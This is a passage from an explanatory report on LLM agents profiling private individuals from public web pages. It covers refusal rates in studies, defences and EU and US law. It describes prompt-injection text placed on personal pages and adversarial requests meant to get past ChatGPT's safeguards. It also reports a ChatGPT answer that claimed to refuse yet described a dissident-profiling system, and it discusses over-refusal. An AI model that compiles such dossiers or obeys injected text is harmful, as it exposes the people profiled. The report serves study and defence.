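| Refusing requests | Model companies | Measured: depends heavily on the product |
| A standing instruction to refuse | Model companies | Measured: almost no effect |
| Testing for profiling before release | Model companies | Proposed |
| Rate limits and limits on bulk export | Websites | Measured against mass collection, not against profiling agents |
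| Removing metadata, links and full names | Publishers | Proposed |
| Self-audit followed by deletion | Individuals | Some pages came down; effect on later profiles unknown |
| Removal services | Individuals | A vendor's own account |
| Removing names from text | Individuals, data publishers | Measured: agents still identified many people |
| Text aimed at AI tools on a personal page | Individuals | Measured: almost no effect |
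| Decoys | Individuals | Measured on one volunteer: 5% more spending |

### What the companies' rules cover

The large model companies' usage policies forbid users from invading other people's privacy, and the account bans described earlier show that OpenAI and Anthropic enforce their rules at least sometimes. But a general rule doesn't make clear whether a user may ask a model to summarise what a parish newsletter, a choir's web page and a saucepan review reveal about Tom. All three are public, and the harm comes from combining them. A ban also comes too late to protect Tom if the model has already written the dossier, so whether the model refuses matters more.

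Refusals seem to work best when the request involves obviously sensitive data. *AudAgent* (2025) tested how four agents, each built on a mainstream provider's model, handled US Social Security numbers. All four refused to process the numbers with web search tools, even though most of the agents' privacy policies did not explicitly protect such data. The paper still concludes that a model's training is not reliable protection on its own, and proposes separate software that monitors an agent as it runs and blocks forbidden data.

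Models and filters can easily recognize a Social Security number because it has a fixed format and few innocent uses in a web search. A search for Tom's rehearsal night is harder to flag because the information has no fixed format and most people who look it up want to join the choir.

### How often models refused

Chen and colleagues recorded refusals while profiling 30 consenting researchers. They tried several commercial models in up to four modes, then used four models inside their own agent.

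| How the model was used | Setups tested | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without web access | 5 | 0%, 10%, 70%, 70% and 97% |
| With web search | 5 | 0% in all five |
| With web search and extra reasoning | 5 | 0% in all five |
| In "deep research" mode | 5 | 0% in four, 100% in one |
| Inside the researchers' agent | 4 | 3%, 3%, 17% and 30% |

The models refused most often without web access, when they could do the least damage. Almost everything they said about the researchers in that mode was false, and even the most accurate of the five setups got only 7% of its facts right, so the refusals mainly prevented invented profiles. The models stopped refusing in the two ordinary search modes, where some of them could find real information.

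How often Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused depended heavily on the product around the model. It refused 70% of the requests without web access, none with search and extra reasoning, and all of them in deep research mode. Inside the researchers' agent, it refused one request in 30. Google had evidently found a way to make one of its products refuse, so the low refusal rates elsewhere were not technically unavoidable. The test doesn't show how many harmless requests about people deep research mode would also have refused.

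With 30 requests per setup, an observed refusal rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Even a product that refused 10% of requests would profile most of the people its users asked about.

Chen and colleagues also tested a standing instruction telling the model to refuse privacy-related tasks, a simple defence that a model company could apply at once. They tried it with four models at four stages of their agent's work. It blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations. In the other, GPT-4o failed to complete 6.88% of the requests, or about 35 of 510. This figure may overstate the effect, because the researchers also counted badly formatted answers as successful defences.

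This result shows that a written instruction is not a sufficient defence, at least for those models. Chen and colleagues did not test training a model to recognize profiling, or using separate software to review a whole investigation, so the result is weaker evidence about those defences.

### Newer tests

The models in that trial date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The best evidence on a more recent product comes from *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, which tested the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The researchers wrote 55 plain requests for help with surveillance, on subjects from camera networks to profiling individuals, and read every answer themselves. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of them (60%).

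ChatGPT helped with six of the seven plain requests about physical surveillance systems but only two of the seven about automated surveillance workflows. The study's 53.3% figure for automated workflows is the share of 15 requests that ChatGPT answered, not the share it refused. About half of those 15 were adversarial requests designed to get past its safeguards.

Some apparent refusals also withheld very little. In reply to a plain request about suppressing protests, ChatGPT said it couldn't help identify or profile dissidents, then described how a system for doing so would work. Software that counted refusals by looking for an opening apology would have scored this answer as safe.

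The study has limits as evidence about profiling. The researchers mostly asked for advice, code and system designs, not for a dossier on a named person. They made each request only once and warn that the requests are not a representative sample, so the 60% applies to those 55 requests, not to ChatGPT's behaviour in general. The test will be hard to repeat because OpenAI doesn't disclose which model version the public site uses.

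Other recent evidence is mixed. In Futurism's test, Grok almost never refused to look up a home address, but other leading chatbots declined. Those chatbots may recognize a request for someone's address more readily than a general request for information about a person. When Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews, 22 attempts ended without a name, but that figure includes both refusals and cases where the agent found no convincing match, so it doesn't show how often the model refused.

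The agent in the December 2026 trial by Paleka and colleagues completed dossiers on about 140 people, so refusals didn't stop it. Those people had consented, however, and a model told of their consent would have had less reason to refuse.

### Why profiling is hard to refuse

Profiling consists mostly of ordinary tasks, such as searching for a name, reading and summarizing a page, and checking whether two passages describe the same person. People routinely ask models to do each of these things for reasons unrelated to surveillance. A model asked to list the members named on a choir's web page has no obvious reason to refuse.

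The company hosting a model can often see a whole investigation, which shows the user's purpose more clearly than a single request does. It could look for accounts that research one private person after another, or that keep returning to the same one. But it would have to analyse users' conversations more closely, which would reduce their privacy. It also couldn't do this for open-weight models running on other people's computers.

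Even a company that can see the full conversation would make many mistakes if abuse is rare. If 20 of every 1,000 requests about private people came from stalkers, a filter that blocked 90% of those and 10% of the rest would stop 18 requests from stalkers and 98 from people with legitimate reasons. About 84% of its refusals would be wrong. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones.

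According to 爱范儿, the researchers who ran the December trial want AI companies to make it a priority to prevent their models from being used for intrusive investigations of ordinary people. They propose testing models for this ability before release, as companies do for cyberattacks. Such tests would at least produce refusal rates for current models. To be useful, they would also have to include legitimate searches, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on abusive requests.

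### Searches worth allowing

Some searches about private individuals protect other people. A woman meeting a stranger from a dating site may want to check that his name and job are real. A journalist may need to find out whether the owner of a failed care home has run others, and a buyer may check a small company's directors for past bankruptcies. If models refused all of these searches, people with money could still hire an investigator, but the woman probably couldn't afford one.

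In the December trial's final questionnaire, 42% of volunteers said that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said that they should usually help, 爱范儿 reports. The other 44% chose neither. Refusal didn't have majority support even among people who had volunteered to be the subject of a dossier and could see what an agent might find.

A company could also base refusals on how much the user asks for. A user checking that a date works where he says he does needs one fact, whereas a dossier might also include his former partners, his parents' address and his debts. A model could answer the narrow question and decline the open-ended one. This would preserve many of the benefits of searching with much less harm to the person searched, although a stalker may need only one fact. None of the refusal tests described here compared narrow and open-ended requests about the same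 people.

### What websites can limit

*Social-HUMINT* reviews the defences of five large social platforms. These defences include privacy settings, restrictions on the data that outside software can request, rate limits, and systems that detect and ban abusive accounts. Instagram, X and TikTok accounts are public by default, except that TikTok makes accounts private for users under 16. LinkedIn shows less of a profile to people with more distant connections, and X lets users stop others from finding them by email address or phone number.

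Privacy settings work because a stranger's agent can't read a post the site won't show it. But most people keep the defaults, and Tom's settings don't affect what his choir posts about him. Chen and colleagues add that platforms often retain public data after offering users a privacy mode or a delete button.

Restrictions on outside software have become less effective. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, platforms cut back the organized data feeds they offered developers. Anyone who wanted the same facts then had to extract them from pages designed for human readers, which was slow and unreliable. Language models do this well. In *Social-HUMINT*'s own trial on participants' public data, a system built from language models extracted facts with an F1 score of 97.3%, and its inferences about unstated traits averaged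 4.73 out of 5.

Rate limits do more against mass collection than against a search for one person. If a forum let each user read the full histories of 100 accounts a day, one user would need almost two and a half years to collect the 89,000 Hacker News histories in the largest matching test. Limits on bulk export similarly prevent a user from downloading everything at once. Large services can impose such controls, as WhatsApp has with its new limits, but a site also has to recognize groups of accounts used to split the work.

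An agent looking for Tom would probably never reach a limit like that. In Chen and colleagues' first trial, the most productive versions of the agent cited about 12 to 14 pages per person, spread over many sites. A limit strict enough to stop it would also stop an ordinary reader looking at the choir's concert photographs.

Platforms may be reluctant to restrict the kinds of AI tools they offer themselves. Chen and colleagues reviewed the policies of ten large social media services that had added AI search or assistants, and found that half explicitly use what their users publish as material for these features. Limits on outside software do not restrict a platform's own assistant.

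### What publishers can leave out

Universities, employers and clubs control many of the pages that agents rely on. Chen and colleagues suggest that these publishers strip hidden data from files before posting them, avoid linking a person's profiles automatically without permission, and use initials instead of full names where initials would do. The researchers didn't measure how much shorter these steps would make the profiles that agents compile.

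Stripping hidden data from PDFs and images would probably have a small effect, since fewer than a quarter of those the agent collected in one set of runs exposed details such as an author's name or camera model. It is still worth doing, because it is easy and readers lose almost nothing.

Links may matter more. One volunteer's homepage led the agent to a social media account, where posts revealed the volunteer's weekly routine. Without that link, the agent would have needed another way to find the account. But people usually publish such links because they want readers to follow them, so the best a publisher can do is let each person decide whether to include them.

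Leaving out names has a similar drawback. If the parish newsletter announced that "T." had won second prize for his leeks, a stranger searching for Tom's full name would be less likely to find the page, and most of the village would still know who had won, but Tom might be disappointed not to see his name in print. Asking him first would be courteous and require no technology.

### Deletion and self-audits

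People can't ask for the removal of pages they don't know about. In a self-audit, they search for information about themselves, or have an agent do it, to find out what a stranger could learn. Chen and colleagues' agent and the *Social-HUMINT* system are both meant partly for self-audits.

Chen and colleagues report that some of their volunteers stopped posting on revealing platforms and began separating their accounts. The erasure requests described earlier also removed some pages, but the researchers don't give a success rate. Running the agent again after the removals could have shown whether the sensitive conclusions disappeared or the agent still reached them from other pages.

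Deletion is less effective when a fact has been copied, because an agent needs only one remaining copy. If a fact appears on three pages and each removal request has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all three pages will disappear is only about 51% (0.8³). Web archives may also keep older versions of a page after its owner has changed it. Deletion is therefore most useful for a fact with a single source, such as a phone number on an old club page.

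A company that blocks all profiling also blocks people who want to check their own exposure, because a model can't easily verify that a user is the person being profiled. These people can't use the strongest publicly described agent either, because its developers withheld it to prevent misuse.

Removal services file removal requests for their customers, mainly with data brokers. Kanary, one such service, says in its August 2026 post *Poisoning the Well* that it has sent over 5 million requests since 2020 and now receives more refusals. It also says that some data collectors have begun calling themselves identity verification or fraud detection companies to get around new rules.

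The number of requests measures how much work Kanary has done, not how often it succeeded. The company also has a commercial interest, since the post promotes decoys as an alternative. Still, a removal company gains little by advertising that its requests often fail, which makes the complaint somewhat more believable. A fair test of these services would count each customer's listings before and several months after signing up, and compare the results with those of people who filed their own requests.

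### Anonymizing what one writes

Removing names from a text is a weak defence if the rest of it stays specific. Lermen and colleagues removed the direct identifiers from Hacker News profiles, and their agent still identified two-thirds of the people. The researchers note that even sophisticated text sanitization leaves enough meaning for someone to work out who wrote the text.

Revealing fewer specific details under each name seems to give better protection. The same agent did much worse with the Reddit users who had asked for career advice, often in generic terms. In the test on film opinions, people who had mentioned only one film in both places were far harder to match than those who had mentioned ten or more. These comparisons involve different people, so they don't prove that any one person could reduce their risk by the same amount by revealing less.

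The drawback is that specific details often make a post worth reading. If Tom asked the gardening forum about "a vegetable" in "a garden", nobody could tell him why his leeks were splitting. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about online communities in general. They write that researchers generally found only one effective remedy for anonymized databases, which was not to release the data, but a forum can't do that without closing.

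### Misleading the agent

Some people might prefer to leave their pages up and confuse the software that reads them. Chen and colleagues tested two ways to do this on personal pages, adding text that told an AI tool to ignore its task and adding made-up facts. They tried each method alone and both together against four models. The highest success rate was 0.23%, and the rate was zero in 10 of the 12 combinations.

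Dekens's warning about prompt injection, described earlier, concerned the same weakness from the investigator's side. Prompt injection can threaten investigators and still be an unreliable defence for private people. A hostile source can choose its target and keep trying until an instruction works, while a private person has to defend a page against every model that might read it and never learns which attempts failed.

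Decoys target the agent's conclusions rather than its instructions. In the December trial, the researchers tested decoys on one volunteer, hoping to mislead the agent or use up its budget. Besides the false birth year and home town mentioned earlier, they slightly changed the dates of an internship and thanked the invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent detected the attempt, and checking on the girlfriend raised its spending by only 5%.

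At the average price of about $100 per dossier, a 5% increase is $5, which would hardly discourage someone particularly interested in the volunteer. For someone profiling 100,000 people, the extra cost would be $500,000 if they all planted equally good decoys, but almost nothing if only a few did. The person planting a decoy also takes a risk, since an employer who reads that an applicant has been hiding their trail may not ask why.

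A larger or older set of false details might work better, especially if the details agreed with one another. Kanary says it has started experimenting with decoys for its customers. The best evidence so far, from a test on one person, is that a few scattered falsehoods hardly hinder the agent, which can still find most of the true facts.

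## What does the law allow when the facts are already public?

People in both the European Union and the United States may generally read public pages about one another, but the two systems differ on what someone may then do with the facts. EU data protection law covers public facts and limits how companies and employers use them, but it often exempts people acting for private reasons. US law mainly restrains the government, and most private profiling is lawful unless the searcher stalks, threatens or breaks into something.

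| Who compiles the profile | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A private person, for private use | Often outside data protection law | Usually lawful |
| A private person who publishes it | Data protection law applies, with allowances for journalism | Often lawful, unless the aim is to threaten or harass |
| An employer | Needs a legal basis and must usually tell the person | Few limits on its own searches, more on reports it buys |
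| A data broker | Same duties as an employer | Depends on the state |
| The police | Separate EU rules | Constitutional limits on tracking, unclear for public web pages |

### Is a profile more than its parts?

On one view, a person has no further claim over a fact once it is public. Anyone may read each of the three pages about Tom, so it would be odd to forbid someone from reading all three and working out when his house is empty. A ban would punish people for reaching a true conclusion, and it is hard to say how many pages would be too many.

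The other view is that the conclusion is new information, which neither Tom nor anyone else chose to publish. Supporters can point out that the law already treats some patterns differently from the acts that make them up. A hundred unwanted phone calls can be stalking, even if each call would be lawful on its own.

The law can restrict publishing a fact about everybody even when anyone may look it up about one person. Finland lets the public see what other people earn, and two companies had published the incomes of about 1.2 million people. The Finnish authorities ordered them to stop processing the data on that scale, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that the order didn't violate freedom of expression.

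### Public facts under EU law

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person and has no general exemption for public information. Collecting, consulting and combining such information all count as processing, which requires a legal basis. An employer who uses an agent to profile Tom would most likely rely on a "legitimate interest", which is valid only if Tom's own interests don't outweigh it. Checking a degree he lists might pass that test, but looking into his former relationships almost certainly wouldn't.

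The employer must also normally tell Tom within a month that it holds the data and where they came from. This could alert him to a profile he had no technical way of noticing, but only if the employer obeys. The rule has exceptions, including one for when telling people would take disproportionate effort.

Stricter rules cover sensitive subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. They make an exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but that exception wouldn't cover a remark about Tom in somebody else's newsletter. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that data that reveal someone's sexual orientation only indirectly can still count as sensitive. An agent's inferences can therefore fall under the stricter rules even when none of its sources mentions a sensitive subject.

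The largest gap is the household exemption, which puts "purely personal or household" activity outside the GDPR. The Court of Justice interprets it narrowly. In 2003, the court denied the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues, including one's foot injury, on a public web page. In 2014, it held that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street.

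Someone who publishes a dossier online therefore loses the exemption, and so does a landlord who compiles one to choose tenants. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a man who profiles a former partner and keeps the result to himself. The camera ruling suggests that watching people outside one's own household isn't purely personal, but the court doesn't appear to have ruled on a private dossier. Even if he is exempt, the GDPR can still apply to the company that supplies his agent because, according to its preamble, the exemption doesn't cover those who provide the means of processing the data.

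### Erasure and the Google Spain ruling

People can ask an organization to erase data about them, but the organization can refuse if it needs the data for reasons such as freedom of expression or a legal duty. The best-known ruling on the subject, *Google Spain* (2014), concerned a man whose debts had led to a property auction. A newspaper had printed the official notices of the auction in 1998, and they still appeared when anyone searched for his name.

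The Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove links to a newspaper page from searches for a man's name, even though the newspaper could lawfully keep the page online. It reasoned that searching for a name produces a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very difficult to assemble. Paleka and colleagues cite the ruling as recognizing that aggregation can interfere with privacy even when every source is public. The reasoning fits an agent's dossier better than a page of search results, because the dossier connects the facts as well as listing them.

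Google has to remove a link only from the results of searches for the person's name, so an agent that searches for the town and the auction may still find the notice. In 2019, the court ruled that EU law doesn't require Google to remove links worldwide. An agent running outside the EU might therefore see results that a person searching in Madrid would not.

Agents are also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rule that organizations collect data for a specific purpose. *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (Minssen, 2026) argues that systems that pursue open-ended objectives and create their own workflows fundamentally challenge this kind of law. For example, an employer may have a legitimate reason to check an applicant's degree, but its agent may return information about the applicant's divorce.

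### Does the AI Act reach profiling?

The EU's AI Act covers only some uses of AI to gather public information about people. It bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, but has no equivalent ban on compiling written profiles from public pages. It classes some uses as high-risk, including systems for selecting job applicants and some police profiling, and requires human oversight and record-keeping for them. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

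People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties under the Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess "systemic" risks, which can include risks to fundamental rights. Regulators might use this duty to require the pre-release profiling tests that the December trial's researchers want, but the Act doesn't mention such tests.

### Practical obscurity in US courts

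The US Supreme Court gave legal weight to practical obscurity in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for its summary of a man's criminal record. The Court held that the FBI could withhold the summary, even though the arrests and convictions in such a summary might already be public in scattered courthouses and police stations. The Court saw a vast difference between records that someone could find through a diligent search and a computerized summary in one place.

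That decision interprets the federal freedom-of-information law, so it concerns what the government has to hand over. It didn't stop the journalists from visiting every courthouse themselves, and it would not stop an agent from doing the same through courthouse websites.

Courts have developed a similar idea under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches. Under the mosaic theory, watching someone for a long time can count as a search even if each observation is lawful. The latest major ruling on tracking is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had obtained Google's location records for phones near a robbed credit union, including about two hours of one man's movements. The Court held that this was a search, by six votes to three according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026).

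The opinion repeats an argument from earlier cases. Before digital tracking, following a suspect for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect the police not to do it. The same reasoning could apply to a government that used LLM agents to profile a whole town.

However, the Supreme Court also relied on features of location data that public web pages lack. A phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and many users treat their location history as a private journal. The Court distinguished an older case in which police followed a car on public roads, where anyone could see it. Whether police need a warrant to have an agent combine public posts therefore remains open.

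*Chatrie* also weakens the idea that a search begins only once the government has gathered enough data. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and the Court replied that the amount doesn't matter. It asked how a time limit would work, and whether an officer could wait half an hour and request another six hours. A law that capped the number of facts agents could gather about a person would have the same problem.

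The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrain Tom's employer or neighbour, because it binds only the government and those acting for it. People can sue one another for invasion of privacy, but these claims rarely succeed when the information is public. In 1970, New York's highest court considered the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's claim that General Motors had invaded his privacy by investigating him. The court held that questioning his acquaintances wasn't an invasion of privacy, because they already knew what they told the investigators. But it accepted that following someone too closely could invade their privacy, even in public.

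The searcher may have little constitutional protection either. Fallon (2026) reports that in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, Pennsylvania's highest court found that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Police had asked Google who had searched for a victim's name or address before an attack. The same technique might identify someone who used an agent to search for a person, if the search provider kept a record.

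### Data brokers and California's deletion platform

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that most states lack comprehensive privacy laws and that the country has no legal framework for AI agents. However, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older law, covers companies that sell background reports for decisions about jobs, loans or housing. These companies must take reasonable steps to make their reports accurate, and the people described can dispute mistakes. Most of these rules probably don't apply to an employer that runs its own agent, although its report may contain the same kinds of mistakes.

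Four states regulate data brokers specifically, according to Mondaq (2026), but only California lets people send one deletion request to every registered broker. The state's Delete Act created the system, called DROP. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that residents have been able to submit requests since January 1, and that brokers had to begin processing them on August 1. Each of the more than 600 active brokers downloads the requests as hashes, compares them with its own records, and has 45 days to delete what matches. Hashes match only if the details are identical, so an old email address or a different spelling can prevent a deletion.

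According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, more than 300,000 people had signed up by August, or somewhat under 1% of Californians. Brokers must check for new requests at least every 45 days. The fine for ignoring a request is $200 a day, according to the law firm Fenwick (2026). At that rate, ignoring one request for a year would come to $73,000.

Safar (2026), in *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?*, reports that only about 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests by the regulator's August board meeting. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because brokers were still within their first 45 days. The regulator said it would review the first 90 days (Manatt, *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*, 2026), which should give a better picture.

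California's privacy agency has penalized companies for not registering on time. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a Virginia company that agreed to pay $36,400, equivalent to $200 a day for 182 days.

The platform's more important limit for agents is that California's definition of personal information excludes much of what is lawfully public, including government records. A broker may therefore be able to keep an address taken from a property register, and an agent can consult the register without a broker. In this respect, California law treats publication as ending most of a person's claim to the information, while the GDPR does not.

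### Addresses, doxxing and stalking

Some American laws protect home addresses, mostly for particular groups. New Jersey lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families demand that companies stop disclosing their addresses, and data brokers have challenged the law on free speech grounds. Most states also have programmes that give survivors of domestic violence or stalking a substitute address for public records. Someone like Tom, who has no such job and no known stalker, usually can't use either protection.

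Doxxing laws tend to depend on what the searcher publishes and why. In California, it is a crime to distribute someone's personal information electronically in order to make them fear for their safety, if the information is likely to lead others to harass them. Compiling the same information without distributing it does not break that law. The Netherlands went further in 2024 and made it a crime to obtain identifying data in order to frighten someone, even before anything is published. Prosecutors still have to prove that intention.

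Stalking laws usually require repeated conduct directed at the victim. A secret dossier could be strong evidence of stalking if the searcher later turned up at the victim's house. A single evening of searching by an agent might not meet the legal requirement on its own.

### Licensed investigators and people with agents

Most US states license private investigators. California normally requires 6,000 hours of paid investigative experience, an exam and a criminal background check. Investigators may not knowingly give a client a false report, and they generally need the client's approval before telling outsiders what they found. In Spain, clients must show a legitimate interest before a detective can take the case, a rule more directly relevant to profiling.

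These duties apply to people who investigate for others as a business. Someone who runs an agent for their own purposes needs no licence, just as they needed none to use a search engine. But a person who wanted a thorough investigation used to have to hire a professional, who could refuse the work and could lose their licence for breaching these duties. With an agent, that person can investigate without hiring a professional or, in Spain, being asked about their interest in the target.

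Selling profiles made by an agent could require a licence. The law seems untested on whether the company behind a general-purpose agent is itself conducting investigations for paying customers.

### Where computer misuse begins

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In 2021, the Supreme Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. A federal appeals court applied this to LinkedIn in 2022 and found that collecting profiles anyone could see without logging in probably wasn't unauthorized access. LinkedIn still won its claim that the company collecting the profiles had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Scraping public pages can therefore lead to a lawsuit even when it isn't a crime.

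Logging in with a password from a leaked database is clearly illegal. Guessing web addresses or testing which accounts exist is harder to classify. In 2012, a jury convicted a man after he and an associate obtained about 114,000 iPad users' email addresses by sending guessed identifiers to an AT&T server. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because he had been tried in the wrong state, and it did not decide whether the access was illegal.

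Under the gate test, a password-reset page that responds to anyone seems open, even if it reveals something about someone else's account. Under British law, however, knowingly accessing data without permission can be a crime even if no security measure prevents it. It is also an offence, with some defences, to knowingly obtain personal data without the consent of the organization responsible for them. That could apply to searches of stolen databases that are easy to reach.

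### Should the law limit automated collection?

Paleka and colleagues call for legal limits because cheap profiling would otherwise give power to governments and others. 爱范儿 argues that the law should extend to the large-scale automated collection and analysis of public information, since publishing a fact doesn't mean agreeing to every use of it.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* suggests a different kind of limit, which would let an agent process only the personal data needed for a task its user has specified, unless the user gave informed consent to more. This would protect users from their own agents but do little for Tom, because a user could ask the agent to find out everything about him, and that task would require all of his personal data. A rule that protected him would also have to limit the tasks users can set.

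Press freedom is the most serious objection to restricting the compilation of public facts. Reporters often combine public records about people against those people's wishes, and some now use agents to help. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a related argument that people's right to receive information could protect AI systems that help them find and combine it. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, so a broad US ban on compiling public facts would probably face a serious challenge. European law leaves more room for restrictions. The GDPR requires countries to make allowances for journalism, but the Finnish case shows that those allowances don't have to cover publishing data about a million people.

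Researchers would need an exemption too. The December trial could have gone ahead under a consent rule, but the WhatsApp study could not have, because nobody can ask 3.5 billion account holders for permission. An exemption limited to universities would shut out independent researchers like the one who found Google's phone number flaw. If anyone could claim the exemption, data brokers would do so by describing their work as research.

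The last objection is that nobody could enforce a limit. Regulators can't see what someone does at home with a downloaded model, and even a known company can be hard to punish. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for collecting public photographs of faces. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and noted that the company didn't seem to have changed its behaviour.

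This objection is much stronger for a single search than for mass profiling. Suppose each person profiled has a one in 1,000 chance of finding out. Someone who profiles one person will almost certainly go unnoticed, but if an organization profiles 10,000 people, at least one of them will almost certainly find out (the probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, if the chances are independent). Organizations also have employees who can report them and money to pay fines. A limit on bulk profiling could therefore work reasonably well even if it caught no stalkers, who would have to be dealt with under stalking and harassment laws.
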